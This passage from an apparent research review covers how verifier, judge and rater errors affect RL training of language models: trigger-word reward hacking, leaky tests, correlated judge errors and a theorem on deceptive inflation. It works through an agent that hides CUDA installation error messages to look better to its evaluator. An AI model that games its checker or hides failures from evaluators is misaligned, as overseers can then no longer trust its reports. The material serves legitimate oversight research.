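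The plateau with near-miss answers came quickly. By about step 50, the policy had learned to get close, so the checker was accepting almost every wrong answer. More exact answers then earned little additional reward.

The two trigger words had different effects because the policy answered differently with each. After training with "Certainly", it usually opened with that word and then worked through the sum properly. It also kept most of its ability. Given 16 attempts, Qwen3-1.7B found the right answer to 90.0% of the questions, compared with 91.0% after training with the faultless checker. After training with "python", the policy wrote what looked like a Python program, followed by an invented result. For the sum above, it gave −33.054, when the answer is 79.637. Even with 16 attempts, it solved only 4.0% of the questions.

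The size of an error region did not reliably predict how much it harmed training. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of near-miss answers that the checker accepted, keeping only those above the right value or only those below it. The checker accepted fewer wrong answers at the start of training, but the final results were worse, especially for OLMo3-7B. The researchers suggest that a one-sided range pushes the policy to overestimate or underestimate. A policy with imprecise arithmetic does best by aiming for the right value when it lies in the middle of the accepted range, but a one-sided range puts the right value at the edge, so aiming to one side of it is safer.

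Making the trigger unreliable reduced the harm. When "python" led to acceptance only 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not collapse completely, and Qwen3-1.7B began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, the policies stopped exploiting the word and learned almost normally. This may be because the true reward and bias for a wrong answer with the word then add up to 0.5 on average, which is below the policy's average reward once it solves more than half of the questions.

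The general pattern held in three repeated runs, with two other training algorithms, and with the larger OLMo3-32B. It was also hard to reverse. Alternating with a faultless checker prevented the "python" collapse only when training used that checker every second step.

### Which triggers cause a collapse

Egashira and colleagues explain the difference between trigger words with a quantity they call conditional advantage. For a trigger t, let S_t be the set of sampled outputs that contain it, and let A*(y_i) be the advantage that output y_i would get from a faultless checker. The conditional advantage is the average over the set:

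$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y_i \in S_t} A^*(y_i)$$

The trigger's conditional advantage is positive when outputs with the trigger tend to be better than average and negative when they tend to be worse. In a group of eight answers with two right ones, a faultless checker gives each right answer an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer −0.58. If the trigger appears in both right answers and one wrong answer, its conditional advantage is +0.96. If it appears only in wrong answers, its conditional advantage is −0.58.

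To test the idea, the researchers chose about 60 three-word phrases that each appeared in 5% to 15% of an untrained model's outputs. They trained a separate policy for each phrase, using a checker that accepted any output containing that phrase. Four of the phrases show the main patterns.

| Trigger phrase | Conditional advantage | Initial frequency | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 0.02 |
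| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 0.89 |
| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1% | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1% | 0.72 |

The top two phrases have almost the same conditional advantage but led to opposite outcomes. "Reason step by" comes from the prompt, and the policy learned to keep repeating the prompt instead of answering. "Let me verify" was less common, and the policy learned to give right answers without it before the phrase spread. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread along with correct reasoning, even when they were fairly rare at first. These phrases led to plateaus because, once they had spread, the policy could get full reward without improving further.

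The experiment used one task and one run per phrase, so it does not give a precise threshold for danger. Conditional advantage is also hard to measure where it would be most useful, because computing it requires the outputs' true reward.

### Why false negatives usually do less harm

A checker that makes only false negatives never rewards a wrong answer, so a policy can increase its reward only by giving right answers in a form the checker accepts. With false positives, some wrong answers also earn full reward, and some of these may be easier to produce than right answers.

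The checker that rejected English had a false-negative rate close to 100% at the start, because almost every answer was in English. Egashira and colleagues found that this rate fell quickly once the policies discovered answers the checker would accept, and accuracy then rose, though with a long delay. Qwen3-1.7B switched to Chinese, while OLMo3-7B inserted repetitive English words that misled the language detector. Both models got around the rule by changing the form of their answers, but they still had to get the maths right.

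One error can also suppress another. When the researchers combined the English rule with the reward for "Certainly" and gave the English rule priority, Qwen3-1.7B again answered in Chinese, so it rarely used the trigger word and training was only delayed. OLMo3-7B collapsed completely under the same combination, so the benefit depends on how the policy avoids the rejected form.

Shang and colleagues give a more general reason for the difference. Because training favours outputs with above-average rewards, a false negative moves the policy away from an output, usually towards better-scoring alternatives, while a false positive can move it towards a bad one. They also prove that some underrating can help. If mediocre outputs are much more common than excellent ones, rewarding them can delay the policy's improvement for a long time, and giving them a low reward speeds up learning. So giving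 partial credit for partly correct answers can be a mistake.

False negatives still harm training. If a checker rejects every answer in some subject, the policy learns nothing about that subject. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of naturally occurring false negatives in which the final score was 51.82, compared with 54.46 when a small model corrected the checker's rejections.

The asymmetry is much weaker for random errors, which a policy cannot seek out. Plesner and colleagues tried various combinations of false positive and false negative rates and found no general preference for one kind of error over the other. With 50% false positives and 5% false negatives, the best validation score was 0.878, and swapping the rates raised it to 0.896. With 50% false positives and 15% false negatives, swapping the rates lowered the score from 0.886 to 0.860. These are mostly single runs, so differences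 of this size mean little.

Some common checkers make only the more dangerous kind of error, which is accepting wrong answers. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that public tests for programs check necessary conditions. A program that fails any of these tests is certainly wrong, but a wrong program can still pass them all.

### Leaky tests and wrong answer keys

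False positives of this kind do not always misdirect a policy. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied MBPP, a widely used set of short Python problems with about three tests each. An extended version has about 105 tests per problem. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 of the problems in two sets of five runs, each 400 steps long. The two sets differed only in the reward, which came from the original tests in one and the extra tests in the other.

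The policies trained with the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward during training. On new problems, scored with the extra tests, they did 0.20 points worse, with a 90% interval from 0.42 points better to 0.74 worse. The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests stayed at about 15% throughout and did not grow when Zhang extended training to 800 steps. An audit of all 2,821 such programs found that about 48% were actually wrong. The rest failed for other reasons, such as mistakes in the extra tests.

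The untrained models were already making much the same errors, so Zhang concludes that the weak tests rewarded existing mistakes and did not teach new ones. The errors also had little in common with one another. On the problem that produced the most persistent errors, all 55 wrong programs were different. A missing test affects one problem, whereas "python" fooled Egashira's checker on every question.

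Because the mistakes changed so little, Zhang could predict where they would be rewarded. Estimates made before training, from 16 sampled programs per problem, had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the later share of mistaken rewards. A similar audit of the near-miss checker in the arithmetic task would have failed, because the checker's false-positive rate rose to nearly 100% within 50 steps.

Zhang's result covers small models and short programs. Training improved the models by less than three points on new MBPP problems, which left little room for the tests to make a difference. In an exploratory analysis of the new problems whose original tests were weak, the policies trained with the original tests scored 1.60 points lower than the others. Five problems account for 60% of that gap, so the evidence of harm is weak.

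Wrong answer keys did more damage. *Spurious Rewards* used a set of mathematics problems labelled with a model's own wrong answers. Zhu and Kang (2026) rechecked the set in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* and removed 16.4% of it, mostly because the labels were actually right. They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model that had made the mistakes, on the remaining 12,769 problems. Compared with training on correct labels, its accuracy was 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 and 8.5 to 10.0 points lower on competition problems. Averaged over the benchmarks, the loss grew steadily from 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong to 9.8 points when all of them were.

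With one attempt per problem, the model trained on wrong labels did at least about as well as before training, though with several attempts it solved fewer problems than before. Under a theory of random errors, accuracy should have fallen towards zero, because a checker with a wrong key rejects every right answer and accepts some wrong ones, which makes its J negative. Each wrong label applies to a single question, so the policy may have had no general rule for being wrong that it could carry over to new questions. This doesn't help if the labels are too arbitrary. With random whole numbers as the key, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below that of the untrained model.

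Whether the policy exploited the wrong labels depends partly on the definition of "exploit". Gupta and Joshi class the labels as errors that a policy cannot exploit, but Zhu and Kang found that the model earned 149% more reward with the wrong key than with the correct one, which they describe as the model exploiting its own flawed habits. By the definition used here, the errors were exploitable on the training questions because they favoured answers that the policy already tended to give. Unlike in the "python" case, the policy did not find a trick that worked everywhere. Results with biased model judges are also mixed. Gupta and Joshi report that policies exploited six of eight planted biases and never found the other two.

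### Errors in preference labels

When people or models compare outputs, their mistakes also tend to depend on what they are comparing. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, studied this with simulated walking robots. A program compared pairs of movement clips using the true reward, and the researchers then reversed between 10% and 40% of its choices. The reversals were either random or concentrated on certain pairs, such as clips that looked alike or that the reward model rated almost equally. The training method, RIME, tries to filter out mistaken labels but was designed for random mistakes.

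Concentrated errors were often worse than random ones, though not always. With 30% of the labels reversed, the HalfCheetah robot earned an average reward of 473 under random errors and 182 when the errors fell on pairs that the reward model rated almost equally. With 40% reversed, the Walker robot earned 120 under random errors but 360 when the errors fell on similar clips. Results varied widely between the five runs of each setting. Li and colleagues suggest that confusing two similar clips does little harm because their true rewards are also similar.

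Real model errors showed the same effect in a simple task, balancing a pole on a moving cart. A small vision-language model compared images of the pole and chose the wrong one 45.8% of the time. The policy trained on its choices still scored −201, while the same rate of random errors led to −2,237 (scores closer to zero are better). Most of the model's mistakes involved nearly identical images. In a harder task, moving a football into a goal with a robot arm, none of the three vision-language models gave good enough labels for the policy to learn. The goal sometimes almost hid the ball, and Li and colleagues note that a human judge could also miss it.

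## Why more raters and more labels do not remove a shared error

If the goal blocks one rater's view of the ball in a video clip, it also blocks the view of a hundred raters who watch the same clip. Adding raters helps when they make different mistakes, because those mistakes partly offset each other. It helps less when their mistakes coincide more often.

### What averaging removes

Suppose n raters score each output and training uses their average score. Each rater's error has a shared part, which is the same for all of them, and an individual part. Let s² be the variance of one rater's error across outputs, and let c be the correlation between any two raters' errors. The shared part then has a variance of cs² and the individual part has a variance of (1 − c)s². Averaging leaves the first unchanged and divides the second by n:

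$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = s^2\left(c + \frac{1-c}{n}\right)$$

Dividing s² by this variance gives the effective number of independent raters, which is how many raters with unrelated errors would give an equally precise average:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)c}$$

| Raters | Variance, c = 0 | Variance, c = 0.44 | Effective number, c = 0 | Effective number, c = 0.44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 s² | 1.00 s² | 1 | 1 |
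| 9 | 0.11 s² | 0.50 s² | 9 | 1.99 |
| 100 | 0.01 s² | 0.45 s² | 100 | 2.24 |

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured an average correlation of 0.44 among nine model judges. At that correlation, the effective number of judges cannot exceed 1/0.44, or about 2.3, however many judges are added.

The variance does not measure a bias that is the same for every output. If all raters score everything half a point too high, their average is also half a point too high, no matter how many raters there are. GRPO removes this bias when it subtracts the group's average reward. But neither averaging over raters nor subtracting the group's average removes a shared error that differs between outputs, such as a liking for a certain phrase, and the policy can learn to exploit it.

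Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much selecting outputs by their average score across raters can inflate that score. If someone draws K outputs and keeps the one with the highest average, its score exceeds its true value by at most √(2v ln K) on average, where v is the variance of the average error. This assumes that the errors follow a normal distribution with no constant bias. For 32 outputs and uncorrelated errors, going from 9 to 100 raters lowers the limit from 0.88s to 0.26s, where s is the standard deviation of one rater's error. If the raters' errors have a correlation of 0.44, the limit only falls from 1.87s to 1.76s.

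Averaging can still help. Afrin and Shihab had five judges score 32 attempts at each of 120 grade-school maths problems. Choosing by their average score gave a right answer 2.8 percentage points more often than using a single judge, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8 points. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores clearly improved on the plain average, but only 3% of the attempts were correct, which left little room for differences between methods.

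Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that using groups of reward models reduced the exploitation of errors but did not eliminate it, because all the models in a group shared some error patterns. Groups worked better when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when they differed only in fine-tuning. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a policy trained against several evaluators received a smoother reward than one trained against a single evaluator. But late in training, its reward kept rising while its accuracy on grade-school maths fell, as also happened with a single evaluator.

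### Model judges that make the same mistakes

Kohli's nine judges came from seven model families. For each of 1,000 sentence pairs, they decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their majority label as the truth. Kohli then calculated the average correlation between the judges' errors and put it into the formula for the effective number of votes. The average correlation was 0.391, which gives 2.18 effective votes. On RewardBench, a benchmark that asks which of two answers is better, it was 0.44, which gives 1.99.

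All nine judges were wrong on 51 sentence pairs, but independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. In a simulation where the judges kept their individual error patterns but voted independently, the majority was right about 94% of the time. The simulation accounted for some pairs being harder than others, so shared difficulty explains little of the gap between the real and simulated votes. Better ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of that gap across four data sets. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456.

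Judges from different companies still made correlated errors. The three most correlated pairs in Kohli's panel each combined models from different families, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro highest at 0.603. On average, models from the same family were only slightly more correlated than models from different families. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that sharing a developer or base architecture substantially increased the correlation between models' errors, but that more accurate models also had more correlated errors.

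Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared weak and strong judges on RewardBench. Five small open models, each used with two prompts, had a correlation of 0.21, so the ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right much more often, about 92% of the time, but their correlation was 0.56, so the three judges were equivalent to 1.41 independent ones.

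A higher effective number does not always mean better decisions. Combining six strong judges with five weak ones gave an effective number of 3.83, but the majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for three strong judges alone. Hossain and colleagues also reversed up to 20% of the reference labels to simulate a weakness that only some of the judges shared. The effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0, while the majority's decisions became less reliable. The effective number summarises average correlation, so it can fail to reflect a blind spot that affects only part of a panel.

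A judge can also share errors with the policy that it evaluates. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured the similarity of two models by how often they chose the same answers to multiple-choice questions, including the same wrong answers. Accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so the measure corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

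$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here c_obs is the observed agreement, calculated from the probabilities the models give each option, and c_exp is the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy. A value of zero means the models agree no more than independent models would.

Nine judge models, working without an answer key, then marked 39 models' written answers to 8,707 questions. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice versions of the questions, Llama got 51% right and Qwen2.5-7B got 41%. In training, a judge that shares the policy's misconceptions would reward them. Goel and colleagues also found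 that models' mistakes have become more similar as the models have become more capable.

A panel of models can still work well for some tasks. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) tested ways of choosing among 12 candidate answers from one model. Choosing by agreement across different models worked best on every benchmark where scores were not close to the ceiling. The study attributes this to differences between the models' errors, but it also measures a floor on the error rate, set by the errors they share. The type of task may explain part of the contrast with Kohli's results. When there are only two or three possible verdicts, judges who are wrong often pick the same one, whereas wrong answers to a maths problem can differ widely.

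### Errors within a training group

One checker can make the same mistake on many of the answers in a GRPO group. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, examined 24,998 groups of eight answers to maths problems. The estimated correlation between errors within a group was 0.530, so eight answers were worth about 1.70 independent ones. By the same formula, 64 answers would be worth only 1.86.

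The correlation depended on the form of the answer. It was close to zero for answers with units, 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for square roots. A policy tends to write its answers to one question in the same form, so a checker that mishandles that form is likely to misjudge most of those answers. Some of the correlation may reflect the difficulty of the question, which Xin did not separate out. Xin also estimated the correlation using errors identified by rule-based checkers, not the human labels collected for 5,556 of the answers.

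Xin did not test how this correlation affects training, and it may not do much damage. If a checker rejects eight correct answers to a question because they are all fractions, training gains nothing from that question. This is consistent with the experiments by Plesner and colleagues, in which flipping the rewards of whole groups had a milder effect. A checker that favours one form of answer over another within the same group could do more harm.

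### Human raters

Evidence on shared errors is much more limited for human raters than for model judges. Kohli estimates that ten people are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent raters, which is better than the model judges. For this estimate, Kohli drew ten labels at random from the hundred available for each item, rather than following individual raters, and compared them with the majority of the same hundred. If most people misread a sentence, the calculation counts their mistake as correct, so it cannot detect a blind spot that most people share.

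Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked at how consistently people answered in two data sets of human feedback. Inconsistent answers leaned in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, and it moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Random inconsistency would have left the averages roughly unchanged. But the study did not measure error against a known truth, and the raters it removed may also have held different opinions from the rest.

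Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that raters under strain, for example after reading distressing material, may come to prefer answers that offer immediate emotional validation. If this affects 20% of labels and raises the chance of choosing such an answer by 15 percentage points, the overall preference shifts by 3 points. Averaging more labels does not reduce this shared error, even if the raters' errors are otherwise independent. Correlation between raters only makes the shift harder to measure. In an illustration with groups of 200 raters and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

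Training can amplify a small shift in the labels. In a hypothetical example, if the shift moves the preference between two answers from 50% to 53%, a reward model that fits the labels exactly will score the favoured answer 0.12 higher. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the best policy then multiplies the odds of that answer relative to the other by e^1.2, or about 3.3. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit but report no results, and they note that nobody has directly measured the correlation among RLHF raters.

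### Agreement in a blind spot

Unanimous approval is good evidence that an output is right only if at least one rater would have rejected it had it been wrong. Suppose half of all outputs are right, and 5% of the wrong ones have faults that no rater can see. Each rater independently approves 90% of right outputs, 90% of wrong outputs with invisible faults, and 20% of other wrong outputs. One approval raises the probability that an output is right from 50% to 79%, and three approvals raise it to 94%. Nine raise it to 95.2%, and further approvals add practically nothing.

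Training can lower this ceiling. If the policy learns to make faults that raters cannot see, these may eventually make up half of its wrong outputs. Even if half of all outputs are still right, an output that every rater approves then has at most a 67% chance of being right, no matter how many raters there are. Adding raters does not change the share of hidden faults, whereas debate and other oversight protocols are meant to reduce it by making those faults visible.

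Agreement among judges can be misleading. Kohli's judges were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 sentence pairs and wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

Raters disagree only because of their individual errors, so looking for disagreement does not reveal an error they share. With nine raters, raising the correlation between their errors from 0 to 0.44 makes them agree more, cutting the expected variance of scores within the panel from 0.89s² to 0.50s². It also makes their average less reliable, raising the variance of the average error from 0.11s² to 0.50s².

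A panel of judges has much the same limit as the single checker that Moya and colleagues studied. Afrin and Shihab prove that scores alone cannot reveal an error that all judges share. If every judge overrates outputs containing a certain phrase by one point, the scores are the same as if those outputs deserved the extra point. Only outside information, such as an answer key, can distinguish the two cases.

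Mistakes in the answer key are a separate problem because they make all the judges appear wrong at once. Hossain and colleagues tested this by randomly reversing up to 10% of their reference labels, which raised the measured correlation only from 0.208 to 0.226. Random mistakes in the key therefore explain little of the correlation, though systematic ones could explain more.

### More labels

Collecting more labels has the same limitation as adding raters. Suppose people prefer the worse of two clips 70% of the time because of the camera angle. A single label is then wrong 70% of the time, and the majority of nine independent labels is wrong 90% of the time. With 99 labels, the majority is almost certain to be wrong. The extra labels give a more precise estimate of what people prefer, but people still prefer the worse clip.

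Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, calculates how many labels a learner needs when feedback is biased in some contexts. The learner has to determine which of two possible reward functions is the true one. They differ only in a fixed share α of contexts, where labels lean one way or the other by a constant amount ε from an even split. Contexts arrive at random, and labels in all other contexts are coin flips. If γ is the loss from choosing the wrong reward function, then in the worse of the two cases a learner with n labels loses on average at least

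$$\frac{\gamma}{4}\,e^{-n\alpha\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = 4\varepsilon\,\operatorname{artanh}(2\varepsilon)$$

If 1% of contexts are biased and ε is 0.1, this lower limit stays above a tenth of γ until the learner has about 1,130 labels. If someone could identify the biased contexts, about 115 labels from them would be enough to reduce the loss to a tenth of γ. Finding that many would mean searching through about 11,500 contexts.

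The limit in Gaikwad's theorem falls towards zero as labels accumulate. The theorem therefore describes useful information that is rare and weak but that enough labels can recover, although Gaikwad calls the theorem an impossibility result. The proof assumes that the labels lean towards different actions under the two reward functions.

The labelling rule in the paper does not produce that difference when there are only two actions. With ε = 0.1, the better action gets 60% of the labels under one reward function and 40% under the other. The better action also changes between the two functions, so the same action gets 60% of the labels in both cases. The labels therefore contain no information about which reward function is true, and collecting more of them does not help.

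## When the evaluator sees only part of what happened

Extra labels don't help with what the evaluator never sees. Lang and colleagues study RLHF when the evaluator sees only part of what the policy did. They prove that if the resulting policy is not the best one by the evaluator's own standards, then compared with the best policy, either the evaluator overrates it more, or it earns less true reward and the evaluator underrates it less, or both.

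### From events to estimates

A trajectory τ is the full sequence of states that the agent's work passes through, including every file it changes and every error it causes. The true return G(τ) is the sum of the true rewards along the way. A policy's true value is its average true return:

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}[G(\tau)]$$

The evaluator does not see τ, only an observation O(τ), such as a log file. Different trajectories can produce the same log, so the evaluator has to judge what probably happened. Let Bel(τ′ | o) be the probability that the evaluator gives to trajectory τ′ after seeing observation o. The evaluator's estimate is the average return under this belief:

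$$G_{\text{obs}}(\tau) = \sum_{\tau'} \text{Bel}(\tau' \mid O(\tau))\,G(\tau')$$

For example, a log might be consistent with two trajectories, one worth 10 and the other worth 0. If the evaluator considers the first 70% likely, its estimate is 7, whichever one happened.

The belief can be any probability distribution, sensible or not. In other respects the model is generous to the evaluator, who has fixed values and calculates the average correctly. The only noise is in the choices. Shown two trajectories, the evaluator prefers the first with probability

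$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \sigma\big(\beta\,[G_{\text{obs}}(\tau_1) - G_{\text{obs}}(\tau_2)]\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where β is a positive number that is larger for a more consistent evaluator. This is the usual RLHF model of human choice, except that estimated returns replace true ones.

Standard RLHF fits a return function to these choices as if the evaluator had seen both trajectories in full. With unlimited comparisons, the choice frequencies give the exact probabilities, and inverting σ gives the difference between the two estimates. If the estimates are 3 and 1 and β is 1, the evaluator picks the first trajectory 88% of the time, and the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.88/0.12), is about 2. The learned return function is therefore G_obs plus a constant, and the constant doesn't affect how it ranks policies. The learned function includes any error in the evaluator's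 estimates, although the random slips in the choices have no effect on it here.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) notes that the learned return function receives entire trajectories during training, while human evaluators see only part of what happened. The function can therefore give a high score to trajectories in which an error occurred and the agent discarded the error message, because evaluators who never saw the message rated such trajectories well.

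Reinforcement learning then maximises the average of the learned returns, which is the policy's apparent value:

$$R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}[G_{\text{obs}}(\tau)]$$

A policy's true value is high if good trajectories are likely to happen, while its apparent value is high if the evaluator is likely to believe they happened. The same problem arises in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on the evaluator's comparisons without a separate reward model, because those comparisons still reflect only what the evaluator saw.

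### The two errors and the two failures

The evaluator's error on a trajectory is the difference between the estimated and the true return. Lang and colleagues split it by direction:

$$E^+(\tau) = \max(0,\; G_{\text{obs}}(\tau) - G(\tau)), \qquad E^-(\tau) = \max(0,\; G(\tau) - G_{\text{obs}}(\tau))$$

E⁺ is the overestimation error and E⁻ is the underestimation error. In the log example, the estimate of 7 is 7 too high if the worthless trajectory happened and 3 too low if the good one did. Averaging these errors over a policy's trajectories gives its average overestimation, Ē⁺(π), and average underestimation, Ē⁻(π).

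The two failures are defined by comparison with a reference policy, π_ref. A policy shows deceptive inflation if it raises average overestimation and also looks better:

$$\bar E^+(\pi) > \bar E^+(\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad\text{and}\quad R(\pi) > R(\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

It shows overjustification if it lowers average underestimation and is actually worse:

$$\bar E^-(\pi) < \bar E^-(\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad\text{and}\quad V(\pi) < V(\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

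Scott Emmons, one of the paper's authors, illustrated both with his childhood chores in an interview with Filan (2024) on episode 33 of the podcast AXRP. A child who has to clean the house but wants to go play might sweep the dirt under the couch. The parents then think the house is cleaner than it is, which is deceptive inflation. The child might also carry the broom through the living room on every trip so that the parents see it. This gives them a truer picture of the work, but it is overjustification because the detour takes time and interrupts their television.

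Lowering underestimation is usually welcome, since the evaluator learns about good work that would otherwise go unnoticed. Under the definition, it is a failure only when true value falls. Lang and colleagues give the example of a PhD student who has one hour a week with an advisor. If the student spends the whole hour on last week's results, the advisor is better informed, but they have no time left to plan the next steps.

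### The theorem

The theorem compares π_obs, a policy with the highest apparent value, with π*, a policy with the highest true value. Suppose that neither is best by the other measure. If a given trajectory always produces the same observation, then π_obs must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to π*.

The proof starts from a single trajectory. At most one of E⁺ and E⁻ is above zero, so E⁺ − E⁻ always equals the estimated return minus the true one. Averaging over the policy's trajectories gives

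$$R(\pi) = V(\pi) + \bar E^+(\pi) - \bar E^-(\pi)$$

Writing this for both policies and rearranging gives

$$\big[\bar E^+(\pi_{\text{obs}}) - \bar E^+(\pi^*)\big] + \big[\bar E^-(\pi^*) - \bar E^-(\pi_{\text{obs}})\big] = \big[R(\pi_{\text{obs}}) - R(\pi^*)\big] + \big[V(\pi^*) - V(\pi_{\text{obs}})\big]$$

Both brackets on the right are positive because π_obs looks better than π* but is worse, so at least one bracket on the left must also be positive. If the first is positive, average overestimation has gone up, and since π_obs also looks better, this is deceptive inflation. If the second is positive, average underestimation has gone down, and since π_obs is also worse, this is overjustification.

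*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the result as an inequality. A policy that is worse than the best one can look best only if the evaluator's net error favours it by at least the difference in their true values. If the policy is 3 points worse, the error must favour it by at least 3 points more than it favours the best one.

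### When hiding an error message pays

Lang and colleagues apply the theorem to an agent that installs software on a user's computer. It first installs graphics drivers, which are worth 1 point and leave a confirmation in the log. It can then stop or try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics cards. A successful installation is worth another 10 points and leaves a confirmation. A failed one loses 5 points. It also leaves an error message, unless the agent has added a short command that discards error messages. The evaluator dislikes hidden failures, so a hidden failure loses an extra c points.

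The evaluator reads only the log. If it contains the driver confirmation and nothing else, the agent may have stopped there, for a return of 1, or it may have hidden a failure, for a return of −4 − c. Let h be the evaluator's suspicion, the probability given to a hidden failure. The estimated return is then

$$(1-h)\cdot 1 + h\,(-4-c) = 1 - h(5+c)$$

A failure that appears in the log has an estimated return of −4, which is correct. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent added the command, so hiding changes the apparent value only when the installation fails. Hiding raises it if 1 − h(5 + c) is greater than −4, or in other words if

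$$h < \frac{5}{5+c}$$

If c is 1, hiding errors earns a better evaluation as long as the evaluator is less than 83% sure that a log with no mention of CUDA conceals a failure. The threshold is this high because an error message proves that the installation failed, while a log without one may have a harmless explanation. A higher c means a stronger dislike of hidden failures, and it lowers the threshold to 50% when c is 5 and to 10% when c is 45. The chance that the installation succeeds doesn't affect the threshold.

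The table shows the values when c is 1 and the installation succeeds half the time.

| What the agent does after installing the drivers | True value | Apparent value at 50% suspicion | Apparent value at 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 | −4.4 |
| Installs CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Installs CUDA and hides errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

At 50% suspicion, RLHF selects the policy that hides errors. Compared with honest logging, this policy's estimated return is 1.0 higher, but its true return is 0.5 lower. When the installation fails, the evaluator estimates a return of −2 when the true return is −5, an overestimate of 3. Failures happen half the time, so the average overestimate is 1.5. This equals the 1.0 rise in estimated return plus the 0.5 drop in true return, consistent with the proof. At 90% suspicion, the agent does best by logging its errors, which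 is also what the evaluator wants.

### When suspicion backfires

More suspicion solves the problem in this case because trying to install CUDA is a good bet. If the installation succeeds less than a third of the time, the best policy is to stop after the drivers. Suppose it succeeds 10% of the time and c is still 1.

| What the agent does after installing the drivers | True value | Apparent value at 50% suspicion | Apparent value at 90% suspicion |
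|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 | −4.4 |
| Installs CUDA and logs errors | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Installs CUDA and hides errors | −3.4 | −0.7 | −2.9 |

At 50% suspicion, RLHF again selects the policy that hides errors. At 90%, it selects the one that tries to install CUDA and logs the result. If the agent stops without trying the installation, its log looks like a hidden failure, and the suspicious evaluator marks it down heavily. Trying the installation openly shows that the agent isn't hiding anything, but it lowers true value by 3.5 points. This is overjustification, because the loss in true value comes with a drop in average underestimation from 5.4 to zero.

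However suspicious the evaluator is, trying the installation and hiding any error looks better than stopping, as long as the installation has some chance of success. A failed attempt with its error hidden leaves the same log as stopping, and a successful attempt leaves a better one.

In the second worked example, the default log leaves out successes instead of failures. The agent earns 1 point for installing Python and can then install NumPy, a Python library for numerical work. By default, the NumPy installation leaves a message only if it fails. A success without a message is worth 5 points, and a failure is worth −1. The agent can also switch on verbose logging, which confirms a success with a long printout. The evaluator doesn't want to read the printout, so a success with it is worth only 5 − v.

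A log that shows only the Python installation could mean that NumPy installed quietly or that the agent never tried. Let t be the evaluator's trust, the probability given to a quiet success. The estimated return for this log is 1 + 5t. If the installation succeeds with probability p, verbose logging has an apparent value of p(6 − v), and this is also its true value because the log gives everything away. Stopping looks better than verbose logging if

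$$t > \frac{p(6-v) - 1}{5}$$

With p at 0.5 and v at 1, the threshold is 30%.

| What the agent does after installing Python | True value | Apparent value at 10% trust | Apparent value at 90% trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.0 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| Installs NumPy quietly | 3.0 | 0.75 | 2.75 |
| Installs NumPy with verbose logging | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The best policy is to install NumPy quietly, but RLHF never selects it, because a quiet installation leaves the same log as stopping after Python if it succeeds and a worse-looking log if it fails. In this example, too much suspicion does less damage than too much trust. A distrustful evaluator gets the unwanted printouts, which waste 0.5 points, while a trusting one gives credit for NumPy to an agent that stops after installing Python, which wastes 2.0.

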